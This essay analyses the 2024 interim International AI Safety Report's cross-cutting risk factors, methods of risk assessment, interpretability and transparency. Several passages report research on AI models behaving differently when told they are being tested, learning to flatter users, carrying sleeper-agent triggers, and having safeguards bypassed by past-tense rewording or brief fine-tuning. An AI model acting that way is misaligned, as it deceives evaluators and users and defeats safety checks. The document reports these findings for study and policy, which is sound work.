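# Risk assessment and cross-cutting risk factors in the 2024 interim International AI Safety Report

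## The interim report and its distinction between risks and risk factors

The *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI* (2024), by Yoshua Bengio and a group of 75 experts, reviews research on what advanced artificial intelligence can do, what harm it may cause, and how well anyone can measure or reduce that harm. It was an interim edition, followed by two full editions, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which Bengio also chaired, and a second one by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). The interim report's chapter on risks ends with a list of eleven conditions, called cross-cutting risk factors, that make several kinds of harm more likely or worse at the same time. Public health has used the same idea for decades. Smoking, for example, is not a disease, but it makes many diseases more likely. The idea is harder to apply to AI because several of the eleven conditions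 are gaps in what people know, and it is less obvious how a gap in knowledge leads to harm.

### Who wrote it and what it covered

The report began at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. The European Union and the 28 countries there, including the United States and China, agreed to support a shared account of the science. The British hosts commissioned Bengio, a Turing Award winner at the Université de Montréal, to chair it. The UK government's statement at the summit, *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), specified that the report would summarise existing research, recommend no policies, and appear before the next summit, which left about six months to produce it. The government announced the report's publication in a press release of 17 May 2024, *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight*, a week ahead of the AI Seoul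 Summit, which Britain and South Korea co-hosted.

Sixteen writers drafted the text. A panel of nominees from 30 countries, the EU and the United Nations commented on the scope and on the full draft, and senior advisers also helped. Under the rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), Bengio had the final say on the scope, the membership of the writing group and the wording, and panel members who still disagreed could have their views noted. Only Ireland's nominee, Ciarán Seoighe, had his views noted. He found the general tone "excessively negative" and regretted the absence of human-rights assessments. The scarcity of recorded dissent is only weak evidence of agreement, because the contributors wrote that they still disagreed on several questions, "minor and major".

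The writers did not require peer review, because the field moves faster than journals do. Instead, they looked for sources that make an original contribution, engage with earlier work, respond seriously to objections, describe their methods, state their limitations, and have influenced other scientists. The last criterion fits poorly with the reason for waiving peer review, since a month-old paper has had little time to influence anyone.

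Bengio also kept company representatives out of the drafting to avoid conflicts of interest, though the report cites papers by companies and marks them with an asterisk. In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks*, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) praised the report as the most significant step yet towards a global understanding of these risks, but pointed out that the process had no way to take in classified or proprietary data. This matters for the list of risk factors because companies hold much of the best evidence on how they build and test AI, and the writers could use only what had been published.

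The interim report covers general-purpose AI, which it defines as AI that can perform, or be adapted to perform, a wide variety of tasks. It distinguishes a model, which is the mathematical core (such as GPT-4), from a system, which is a product that combines one or more models with other components (such as the ChatGPT app). The report focuses mainly on AI at least as capable as the leading models of early 2024. It leaves out "narrow" AI, which does one job or a few similar ones. Pouget and colleagues noted that this excludes the recommendation algorithms and facial recognition tools that were already having large effects on societies.

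The interim International AI Safety Report sorts risks into three categories. Malicious use is the deliberate use of AI to do harm, for instance through a scam, a cyberattack or a fake pornographic image. Malfunctions cause harms that no user intended, from biased hiring decisions to the contested possibility that society loses control of an AI system. Systemic risks come from the widespread development and adoption of AI, and include lost jobs, rising energy use and simultaneous failures in industries that depend on the same model.

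### The definitions and the eleven factors

The interim International AI Safety Report defines a risk as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm. A risk factor is a condition that increases the "likelihood and/or impact of risks occurring". This phrase is loose, since a risk exists whether or not the harm occurs, but the glossary has a helpful example, in which weak guardrails on a model are a risk factor and the cyberattack they make easier is the risk. A risk factor is cross-cutting when it worsens several risks.

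The writers list seven technical factors:

- People use general-purpose AI in so many ways that nobody can test every realistic use.
- Developers understand very little of how their models work inside.
- Systems can act on goals that nobody intended.
- A faulty system can reach enormous numbers of users quickly.
- Methods of assessing risk are immature and expensive.
- Developers cannot prevent even overtly harmful behaviour in all circumstances.
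- Some developers are building AI agents, systems that plan and act over several steps with little human involvement.

The other four are societal:

- Developers who compete for market share may have little incentive to spend money on reducing risk.
- Regulators can struggle to keep pace with the technology.
- A lack of transparency makes it hard to establish who is liable for a harm.
- It is very difficult to track how people train, deploy and use AI.

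The executive summary lists five risk factors: unreliable behaviour, poorly understood inner workings, agents, slow regulation and competition. It covers assessment under a separate heading. The chapter itself has eleven factors and gives each its own paragraph except immature assessment, because the report's whole third section is about that.

### What a shared cause does to the numbers

The interim report gives no figures for any of this and describes the available methods as too undeveloped for good quantitative analysis. Invented figures can still show how a cross-cutting factor works. Suppose a country faces three AI risks in a given year, and a single factor raises the probability of each by half. Severity is in arbitrary points. Expected harm is probability times severity, which is the usual way to combine the two, although the report's definition does not require it.

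| Invented risk | Severity | Probability without the factor | Expected harm | Probability with the factor | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave of fraud | 10 | 20% | 2 | 30% | 3 |
| Faulty advice in hospitals | 30 | 10% | 3 | 15% | 4.5 |
| Attack on the power grid | 500 | 2% | 10 | 3% | 15 |
| Total | | | 15 | | 22.5 |

The factor adds 7.5 points, so removing it would do as much good as eliminating both fraud and hospital errors. This is the practical reason to study factors. But 5 of those 7.5 points come from the power grid, the rarest of the three harms and the one whose real probability an analyst would know least about. The estimated benefit of tackling a factor can therefore depend mostly on the least certain number in the table.

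Adding up expected harm also hides how much the factor raises the chance that all three harms occur in the same year. If the harms are otherwise unrelated, that chance is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.02, or 1 in 2,500, without the factor, and 0.3 × 0.15 × 0.03, or about 1 in 740, with it. The chance of all three more than triples, although each probability rises by only half.

Uncertainty about whether the factor is present also links the harms. Suppose there is a 50% chance that it is present, which makes the average chance of faulty hospital advice 12.5%. If a wave of fraud arrives, the probability that the factor is present rises to 60%, and the chance of faulty hospital advice rises to 13%. The shift is small because the factor in this example is mild, and a stronger one would link the harms more closely. This link doesn't change the expected total harm for the year, but it makes very quiet years and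 very bad years both more likely, which matters to anyone with a single emergency budget for all three harms.

Fast spread is a risk factor that mainly raises the severity of harm rather than its probability. The interim International AI Safety Report notes that ChatGPT had more than 100 million users within two months of its launch. A fault in a product with that many users does more damage than the same fault in a product with a thousand.

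### Does ignorance raise risk?

Competition easily fits the definition of a risk factor. A company in a hurry may skip a test and release a product with a flaw that the test would have caught, and someone gets hurt. Immature risk assessment fits less clearly. Poor inspection of a bridge makes a collapse harder to foresee, but it does not obviously make the collapse more likely, because a crack is just as dangerous before an inspector finds it as after.

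Ignorance adds to harm only when someone goes ahead in spite of it. In another invented example, 100 AI products await release and ten of them are dangerous. A developer whose tests catch six of the ten, and who acts on the results, releases four dangerous products. A developer who releases everything without testing releases all ten. A developer with no tests who is worried enough to release nothing avoids all ten, but also withholds 90 harmless and perhaps useful products. Better tests make no difference if the developer would ignore the results. Competition is one reason developers go ahead despite their ignorance, so the two factors are hard to weigh separately.

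Ignorance can also cause harm after release, even if nobody made a reckless decision at the start. If nobody tracks how people use a system, a malfunction can continue for months, causing more and more harm, before anyone connects the complaints.

The interim report also says that tests overestimate capabilities as well as underestimate them, and an overestimate may lead a company or a regulator to hold back something safe. Immature assessment still belongs on the list of risk factors, but its effect depends on how people behave when they are unsure. The same is true of at least three other entries: poorly understood inner workings, the lack of transparency and the difficulty of tracking use. These four entries all describe gaps in knowledge, and they make up more than a third of the list.

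### Market concentration

The second awkward case is market concentration, which the interim report leaves off its list of risk factors and puts among the systemic risks, in a section titled "Market concentration risks and single points of failure". The title combines a condition, that few companies can afford to build the leading models, with an event, the failure that might follow. If several banks rely on one model, they may all make the same choice at once and destabilise a market. An attack that blocks access to a widely used AI service could disrupt public infrastructure that depends on it.

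The executive summary says that concentration "makes societies more vulnerable to several systemic risks", which is very nearly the report's definition of a cross-cutting risk factor.

The interim report's choice to class market concentration as a risk has some merit. The report raises the concern that a few companies might come to make decisions that affect everyone, and a person who values dispersed power will count that as a harm even if it never causes a bank to fail. Doctors similarly treat high blood pressure as both a condition in its own right and a risk factor for stroke. Whether concentration is a risk or a risk factor depends on where one stops along the chain of causes and on what one counts as harm.

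A risk can also contribute to a risk factor. The report classes copyright infringement as a systemic risk, but it also notes that fear of copyright lawsuits discourages developers from disclosing their training data, which adds to the lack of transparency, a risk factor. The distinction is still useful, but adding up the report's risks as though they were separate would count concentration twice, once for itself and again for the failures it causes.

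### How the later reports re-sorted the list

The January 2025 International AI Safety Report moved the list of cross-cutting risk factors from the chapter on risks to the chapter on managing them, where it presented six technical and four societal "challenges for risk management and policymaking". The word "challenges" suits poor testing better than "risk factors" did, because poor tests make risk harder to manage whether or not they make harm more likely. It suits AI agents less well, because the report says they "may increase risks", which is what "risk factor" meant.

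The 2025 report merged two technical risk factors, unintended goals and harmful behaviour that developers cannot prevent. Among the societal risk factors, it moved the difficulty of tracking into the passage on transparency and liability, and added society's dependence on a few powerful AI companies. A government can hardly let a company fail if critical sectors cannot do without it, and a company that expects a rescue may take greater risks. Bengio and the other writers conceded that the evidence for this effect is mixed. They also kept market concentration on the list of systemic risks, so it appeared as both a risk and a risk factor.

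In 2026, Bengio and colleagues dropped the division into technical and societal risk factors and instead described ten challenges in four groups. The matches in the last column of the table below are approximate.

| Group in 2026 | Challenge | Nearest entry in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps in scientific understanding | Training captures only part of what developers intend | Unintended goals; harmful behaviour that developers cannot prevent |
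| | Nobody can reliably explain a model's outputs | Poorly understood inner workings |
| | Tests before release are a poor guide to real use | Immature assessment; breadth of uses |
| Information asymmetries | Developers disclose little about training data | Lack of transparency |
| | Cost and unequal access keep outsiders from checking results | None |
| Market failures | Competition sets speed against safety | Competition |
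| | Existing liability law may not suit AI | Unclear liability |
| Institutional design and coordination | AI develops faster than governments can respond | Slow regulation |
| | Many sectors rely on a few models | Fast spread; difficulty of tracking; market concentration (then a risk) |
| | Harms and rules cross borders | Competition, in its remarks on rival countries |

This arrangement separates what nobody knows from what only developers know. Research is needed to fill the first gap, while the second can be filled through disclosure or access.

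Reliance on a few models now counts as a challenge, and the chapter on systemic risks covers only the labour market and human autonomy. This change may owe as much to the report's narrower scope as to any rethinking of whether concentration is a risk or a risk factor. Bias, privacy, copyright and the environment also lost their places when Bengio and colleagues narrowed the whole report to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities.

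The table has no row for agents, so a policymaker who used its ten challenges as a checklist would miss them. Agents came first among the technical challenges in 2025. Among the 2026 challenges, they come up only in passing, under evaluation and liability, although the same report opens by saying that agents can reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier.

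## How the report judged methods of assessing risk

The interim report concluded that current methods of assessing risk "cannot provide strong assurances" against large-scale harm. An assurance is justified confidence that a system will not cause a given harm, which requires much more than a passed test. The report described the usual tests as spot checks, which are useful and necessary but give no quantitative guarantee. Most of these tests measure what a model can do, and it is a mistake to read their results as an estimate of how much harm it will do.

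### Case studies and benchmarks

In a case study, researchers present a few examples of what a model did. Early papers on image generators often relied on a few sample pictures, and researchers introduced GPT-4 partly through its answers to a hand-picked set of tasks. A case study proves that a model can do something at least once, but it can't establish how often the model does it, because the researchers chose the examples.

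A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare different models. Its internal validity is how reliable the score is, which depends on whether a second run would give the same result, whether the answer key is right, and whether there are enough questions. On a test of 100 questions, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way, so another model that scores 85% may be no better. External validity is how well the score predicts performance in real use. A model could reliably get 95% on medical exam questions and still do badly with a patient who describes the symptoms vaguely and forgets to mention one.

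Developers train models on enormous amounts of internet text, which may include a benchmark's questions and answers. This contamination makes scores too high, and it is hard to tell ability from memory. Clumsy prompting makes scores too low, as does testing a model without the software tools it would have in practice. Because the errors run in both directions, an evaluator can't correct them by lowering every score by the same amount.

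Comparing models with people can also be misleading. The human baseline for ImageNet, a well-known benchmark for recognising what is in a photograph, came from the labels of a single graduate student. The report considers comparisons more reliable when they use a varied group of people and allow for reasonable disagreement about the right answer.

### Red-teaming and audits

A benchmark uses the same questions for every model, whereas a red team searches for whatever makes one system fail or cause harm and can change its approach as it learns. That makes red-teaming better at finding worst cases, but it still misses a lot. Ordinary users discovered many of the early "jailbreaks" (prompts that get round a chatbot's safety rules), which the developers' own red teams had apparently missed. Developers do most of the red-teaming of leading models, and the field had no settled best practice in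 2024. Red teams also tend to look for the harms their members can imagine, and those members may have little in common with the people a system affects.

Auditors examine the choices behind a system as well as its outputs. In a data audit they search the training data, where they have found copyrighted work, hate speech and images of child abuse. The New York Times drew heavily on one such audit in its lawsuit against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. But the datasets are vast, and developers often keep them private. A process audit covers how developers built the system. It may reveal, for example, that training on human ratings taught a chatbot to flatter its users, but developers rarely document enough for outsiders to check. (Auditors also need access to the models, which companies do not always grant.)

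An ecosystem audit looks at what happens when people use AI, as in research on how risk scores affected judges' bail decisions in Kentucky. This comes closest to measuring harm. But laboratory volunteers may not behave like real users, and researchers can study real users only after some are already exposed to the risks.

### From clean tests to real use

The interim report says that a successful red-team attack on a model measures neither the probability of harm nor its severity. Suppose a red team gets a chatbot to explain how to break into a parked car. This shows that the chatbot can give the answer, but not how often users will ask for it, how often the chatbot will comply, or whether more cars will be stolen, given that plenty of videos already offer the same advice.

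A result with no failures is just as easy to misread. In an invented example, a developer runs 3,000 tests and sees no failures. If the system fails in a share *p* of uses, the chance of 3,000 clean tests is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.001. The tests therefore rule out, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above roughly 0.1%. At that rate, 10 million uses would lead to about 10,000 failures. To lower the limit to one expected failure in 10 million uses, the developer would need about 30 million clean tests.

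Even that calculation holds only if the tests resemble real use, which is hard to ensure when a system has many uses. This breadth of uses is another of the eleven risk factors. Suppose the tests leave out a language that accounts for 1% of the 10 million uses, and the system fails half the time in that language. That makes 50,000 failures, five times the supposed maximum, even though the system passed every test. Such a gap is plausible, since the report cites evidence that the safety of language models varies considerably between languages. Spreading the tests across more uses is only a partial remedy, because each use then gets fewer tests. If 3,000 tests are divided among 300 kinds of use, each gets ten, and ten clean tests cannot rule out a failure rate of 25% for that use. A spam filter is much easier to test because it does one thing and its mistakes are easy to count.

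### Uplift studies, forecasts and field tests

An uplift study measures potential harm more directly by comparing how well people do a dangerous task, or a safe stand-in for it, with and without AI. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a biology laboratory. In the trial, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete tasks that model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Of these, 77 chosen at random could use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025 with safety filters off, while the other 76 could use only the internet.

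Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) finished the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. A larger share of the AI group also reached the intermediate step in 21 of the 22 cases the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

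This is weak evidence that AI gives no uplift. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success. The models it tested are also well behind those of late 2026, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), however, found that access to AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology problems from about 5% to over 17%. A policymaker who saw only that result would probably overestimate what the same novices could do in a laboratory.

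The laboratory trial also tested forecasting, which the interim report lists among its methods without giving a track record. Subject experts and "superforecasters", people who have predicted outstandingly well in the past, had expected 12% of participants to finish without AI and 27% with it. They overestimated both how well novices would do alone and how much AI would help them. In a Delphi study, experts give estimates in several rounds and revise them after seeing the group's answers. This can cancel out individual mistakes, but not a mistake the whole group shares. One large error isn't enough to reject forecasting, but it is a reason to ask for a range instead of a single number.

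Field tests avoid some of this guesswork because evaluators look for dangers where people will use the system. For example, a hospital can test whether its nurses catch the model's errors on a night shift. The result may not hold in another hospital, let alone a law firm, and a general-purpose model can be used in far too many settings to test them all.

### Methods from other industries

In probabilistic risk assessment, nuclear engineers work out how each pump or valve might fail, how likely each failure is and which combinations could cause an accident. A regulator then compares the resulting probability with a limit. The interim report approved of having a public body decide openly how much risk is acceptable. But the method requires a system that engineers can break down into parts with known failure rates. Nobody can do that for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters (the internal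 numbers that training adjusts) while its developers understand so little of what those parameters do. The report added that some harms, such as bias and misinformation, may not suit this kind of calculation.

Aviation and defence companies must often make a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a product stays within the regulator's limit on risk. This puts the burden of proof on the company, which knows the product best. The regulator still needs enough expertise to spot a bad argument, and a safety case can leave out important dangers. Outside experts can help by writing an opposing "risk case". The deeper problem for general-purpose AI is a lack of strong evidence. On their own, 3,000 tests without a failure would support a safety case only weakly.

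The interim report favoured layers of defence because no single method gives a guarantee. If three safeguards each stop 90% of attacks and fail independently, one attack in 1,000 gets through. If all three rely on the same model and share its blind spots, the figure could be as high as one in ten. The value of the layers therefore depends on how independent they are, which developers would also have to measure.

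Several companies have also set capability thresholds, which require certain protections once a model reaches a given level of ability. A company can write these rules before any model has that ability. The interim report called for more work on whether keeping to any particular set of thresholds keeps risk acceptable. The thresholds rely on tests that can detect when a model has reached them.

The interim report still saw a use for uncertain numerical estimates. An analyst who puts the yearly chance of an AI-assisted attack on a power grid at 2% has to explain how many groups might try and how much AI would add to their skills. Critics can then challenge each assumption separately, which is hard to do with a label like "moderate risk". Even if the estimate is wrong by a factor of ten, it may still help a government decide what to find out next.

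### The evaluation gap

The January 2025 report used the term "evaluation gap" for the mismatch between tests before release and behaviour in use. The 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues gives an example in which researchers trained models to sound warmer. The warm models made 10 to 30 percentage points more errors than the originals but scored similarly on standard benchmarks, so a developer who checked only those benchmarks would have missed the problem.

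Bengio and colleagues also warned that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, a problem that received little attention in 2024. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (November 2026), the pseudonymous researcher peralice gave Anthropic's new model Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference for the earlier Fable 5.1 (57% against 53%). The result is tentative, as the researcher admits, and it shows how the model reacts when told of a test, not whether it can detect one unaided.

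In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, the OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar real situations. All six succeeded less often in the tests, although models that recognise tests might be expected to behave better in them. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed the results substantially. A false purpose shifted the results in the opposite direction from the true one.

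This may also explain the Fable result, because the added line mentioned what the benchmark measured. The finding is convenient for a company that sells AI agents, but it also reflects poorly on the company's tests. If a model's guess about a test's purpose can raise or lower its score, evaluators cannot assume that a bad score errs on the side of overstating the danger. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes a mix of fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial audits. Monitoring real use avoids the problem of artificial tests, but it catches some failures only after they have happened.

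### Measuring the most capable models

The evaluation organisation METR measures AI models by their time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's latest results for public models in November. Its full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original chart showed the horizon doubling every four months, and the new version adds tasks that take people far longer and tasks that are more open-ended.

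Measurement has become harder partly because the older tasks were nearly too easy for newer models. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026), the suite had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and the true time horizon could often be half or double the estimate. The uncertainty was greater for the strongest models. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If a company had promised extra protections for models that reached 24 hours, this measurement could not have shown whether the model needed them.

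Longer tasks would narrow the range, but people have to attempt them first. The online essay *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist time and could easily cost over a million dollars. The scale is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and found that those taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than those taking two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

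Benchmarks have long had a problem with external validity, because their results may not hold outside the test. Models do best where a computer can check the answer. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America, though newer models came closer to being useful than those of a year before. The commentator Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculated that time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart, at 80% success, are 33 times as long as OpenAI sees in its internal work and 41 times as long as Google sees. The ratios partly reflect differences in the tasks, but they still suggest that a long horizon on well-defined problems is a poor guide to what a model can do in an office.

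### Safety of the whole system

Roel Dobbe, of Delft University of Technology, made a more basic objection in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the January 2025 report. He argued that safety is a property of the whole system of people, institutions and technology, and that engineers in other fields have treated software that way for decades. On this view, even a better test of the model alone could not establish whether it is safe to use. For example, whether an AI tool for prescriptions is dangerous depends on the pharmacist who checks its output, how much time she has and whether her manager punishes delays.

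The interim report had already conceded much of this criticism. It called the social effects of AI a "complex socio-technical problem", said more of the affected people should be involved in evaluation, and noted that one might ask "safe to whom?". It also described system safety engineering as concerned with how the parts of a larger system interact, including its context. But its chapter on reducing risk covered only technical approaches, although it said political, legal and social ones were equally important. Dobbe's complaint applies to that separation, because he wants the analysis to include social factors from the start.

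The biology studies partly support Dobbe. Access to AI helped novices greatly with tasks on a screen but much less clearly with laboratory work, so the uplift depended on the people and the equipment as well as the model. Still, a model that can find flaws in widely used software can do so wherever someone runs it, and testing the model is a sensible way to detect that ability. Dobbe's approach is also hard to apply to a model with many uses, since somebody would have to study each new combination of people, rules and software. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot do this for every pharmacy, but a pharmacy chain could do it for its own branches if the developer told it enough about the model.

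## What is hidden inside models and inside companies

A developer may tell a customer, such as a pharmacy chain, too little about its model because it does not know enough or does not want to share what it knows. The interim report often groups both problems under "lack of transparency". The January 2025 report separates them into algorithmic transparency, which is how far people can know what led a model to its output, and institutional transparency, which is how far a company discloses technical and organisational information, such as its safety measures and how it makes decisions. The definitions overlap because both mention training data.

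### Why models come without blueprints

Programmers write a web search engine line by line, so they can identify the part that does a given job and find out why the engine returned a particular result. Developers of a general-purpose model instead choose a training procedure, in which an algorithm adjusts billions of parameters millions of times until the model's output matches the training data. They know the value of every parameter, but not what the parameters do together. Models also spread information across many of their internal units, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which makes it hard to isolate the part responsible for one behaviour. The interim report compared scientists' understanding of these models to their understanding of brains or cells, rather than aeroplanes.

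Interpretability research tries to explain how a model's internal workings produce its outputs. The interim report doubted that it could yet help much with rigorous assessment. Researchers usually have no known correct explanation to check theirs against, and they have documented "interpretability illusions", in which a technique suggests a convincing but misleading explanation. Some techniques also fail basic sanity checks, including some saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly led to a model's answer. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018), which the interim report cites, found that replacing a model's trained parameters with random ones barely changed some maps, so those maps could not have shown what the model had learned.

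The interim report concluded that computer scientists cannot give guarantees of the form "System X will not do Y". Such a guarantee has to cover every possible input, which an explanation of part of the model can't do. A regulator's limit on risk is a lower standard, but AI developers cannot yet show that they meet that either.

### Flattery and other faults that survive training

Opacity makes unintended goals, another of the eleven risk factors, harder to notice. Human raters score a chatbot's answers, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. People often like to hear that they are right, so a chatbot can learn to agree with users even when they are wrong. Suppose users state a correct opinion in 95 of 100 training conversations. A truthful chatbot and one that always agrees would give similar answers in those 95, and raters might prefer the agreeable one in the other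 five. Developers could tell the two apart if they could read a model's goals from its parameters, but they can't, so they have to think of a test that would reveal the difference.

The fault can be dangerous. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical medical chatbot that tells someone who has fainted to go to hospital, then backs down when the user suggests it was only stress. Even with accurate ratings, a model may still behave badly in situations its training did not cover. The interim report gives the example of chatbots that comply with harmful requests more often in languages that were rare in their training data.

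Developers also struggle to remove faults they already know about. The interim report says they cannot ensure that a model will avoid even one specific, plainly harmful behaviour in all the situations they can foresee. The 2025 report describes how further training on only ten harmful examples could undo the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The safety training had apparently suppressed the harmful abilities without removing them. By 2026, attacks on safeguards succeeded less often, but the 2026 report still described their success rate as relatively high. It noted that putting a harmful request in the past tense could be enough to get around the safeguards. A test can show that this trick works but not which part of the model failed, so a developer may block one wording while others still work.

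A product can be safe even if no one can explain how it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew its mechanism. But aspirin has only a few uses, while a general-purpose model has many, and rewording a request can change what the model does. Understanding how a product works matters more for such a model because tests cover so little of what people might do with it.

### What interpretability can and cannot do now

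The survey by Barez and colleagues, published in November 2026, describes several practical successes. One method, PISCES, identifies a model's internal features linked to a concept, such as biological toxins, and edits the parameters that carry them. It reduced models' accuracy on the chosen topics almost to the level of guessing, with little damage to their other abilities. Barez and colleagues warn that certain prompts may still recover some of the knowledge after such methods are used.

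Researchers have also found hidden behaviour that ordinary tests missed. They trained "sleeper agent" models to behave well until a particular trigger appeared, and in 2024 MacDiarmid and colleagues showed that the deception could be detected from the models' internal activity. This is evidence in favour of examining models' internals, although a fault that researchers planted is easier to find than one that nobody suspects.

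Some leading developers now use interpretability techniques alongside other safety tests and to monitor deployed models, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). The same document says it is unclear how much these techniques add beyond what simpler methods can do.

*Pando* (2026) tested that question with specially built models that explained their decisions truthfully, misleadingly or not at all. An AI agent acting as the auditor saw a model's answers to ten questions, sometimes with readings of its internals from interpretability tools, and had to predict the model's other decisions. When the explanations were truthful, an auditor without the tools did at least as well as one with any of them. A tool helped only when it identified the features the decision depended on, which most of the tools failed to do.

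An auditor does not know in advance whether a real model's explanations are truthful, and the interim report warned that models' accounts of their own decisions tend to mislead. Auditors therefore still have reason to look inside models despite the *Pando* result, but that result is discouraging for most current tools, particularly since the experiment was designed to be easier than a real audit.

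Even small models can be hard to explain fully. In their survey, Barez and colleagues recount how researchers explained in 2023 how small networks had learned a type of algebra. A second team argued in 2024 that the explanation was incomplete and offered another, and in 2025 a third team found both incomplete. Size adds to the difficulty. One detailed method can require thousands of hours of computing on specialised chips for a model with nine billion parameters, and the leading models have far more. Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers state how much of a model they examined, because "we found no deception" means little if they looked at 30% of it. The survey and the interim report agree that interpretability gives no guarantee, but their agreement is not fully independent because Bengio advised on the survey and chaired the report. *Pando* also supports the conclusion that interpretability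 gives no guarantee.

### What an auditor can learn

How much an outsider can learn about a model also depends on the access its developer allows. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three levels of access, which the interim report adopted. Suppose an employer uses a model to shortlist job applicants, and an auditor wants to know whether it treats men and women equally.

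With black-box access, she can query the model and read its answers. She might submit 1,000 pairs of CVs that differ only in the first name. If the model shortlists only the man in 70 pairs, only the woman in 30, and treats the two alike in the rest, the name almost certainly matters, because a split that uneven would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 such audits. But the model might also infer an applicant's sex from hobbies or career breaks, and she would have to guess each clue and test it separately.

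White-box access lets her inspect the model's parameters and internal activity. She can check whether the model infers an applicant's sex from a CV with no name on it, then alter the internal signal for sex and see whether the shortlist changes. She needs the second step because a model may hold information that it does not use. She can also search more efficiently for inputs that make the model fail.

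An auditor with outside-the-box access can see the training data, documentation and results of internal tests. She might learn from them that the developer trained the model on past hiring decisions that favoured men, or that its staff found the model was biased and released it anyway. She could not learn what the staff knew from the model's parameters.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should have at least black-box access, partly because the results are sure to match how the system behaves in practice. That last claim now looks too confident, since a model may act differently when a prompt mentions a test. Black-box access is still enough to reveal much of the discrimination in this example, but the auditor needs more access to find its cause and to judge whether the developer was careless.

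The interim report cites proposals to widen outside access to models. A legal safe harbour would protect independent researchers who test a model in good faith. Structured access would let auditors study the full model in a secure environment without requiring the developer to publish the code or parameters. Some researchers want governments to arrange this access.

According to the 2026 report, companies that withhold details of their training data can protect intellectual property, preserve a competitive advantage and improve security, but they can also hide the use of copyrighted or unlicensed work. Structured access would address much of the concern about intellectual property and security. It would do less to ease the fear of copyright suits, because an auditor might find the evidence that a plaintiff needs. Some developers may not know whether they have permission to use their data.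 The interim report cites a finding that about 60% of popular datasets in the most widely used open collections had incorrect or missing licence information.

### Opacity and liability

The interim report argues that opacity makes it hard to hold anyone liable for a harm. This affects safety as well as compensation, because a company that expects to pay for damage has more reason to prevent it. A woman whom the hiring model unfairly rejected would have to get through four steps to establish liability. The table lists the obstacles and two possible remedies. Strict liability makes a defendant pay for harm it caused even if it took care. Mandatory record-keeping would require companies to save the model version, its inputs and outputs, and their own test results.

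| Step | Obstacle | Effect of strict liability | Effect of records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | She may not know that a model ranked her | None | Helps if she has a right to see them |
| Cause | Nobody can explain the model's decision | None | Experts can repeat the decision with one detail changed |
| Responsible party | Data suppliers, developer, software vendor and employer all played a part | Helps if the law says which of them pays | Show who supplied or changed what |
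| Proof of fault | The evidence is confidential, and few agreed standards define careful conduct | Removes the need for it | Show what each company knew |

Neither remedy requires anyone to understand how the model works. Experts can run the saved version on the woman's application many times, with her own name and with a man's. If the application consistently does better with the man's name, they have good evidence that her name made the difference. The interim report's argument is therefore strongest where the law requires proof of fault, and weaker where a court can rely on an experiment like this one.

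Developers would still escape liability for some harms. An experiment can't easily show that months of conversation with a chatbot led someone to a bad decision, and misinformation may do a little damage to millions of people, none of whom loses enough to sue. Strict liability might also discourage useful products, since a developer that cannot find the cause of a fault can only test more, restrict the product or pay damages. A small company could go bankrupt long before it had paid for a catastrophe. Keeping records also raises privacy concerns, because they contain whatever people typed.

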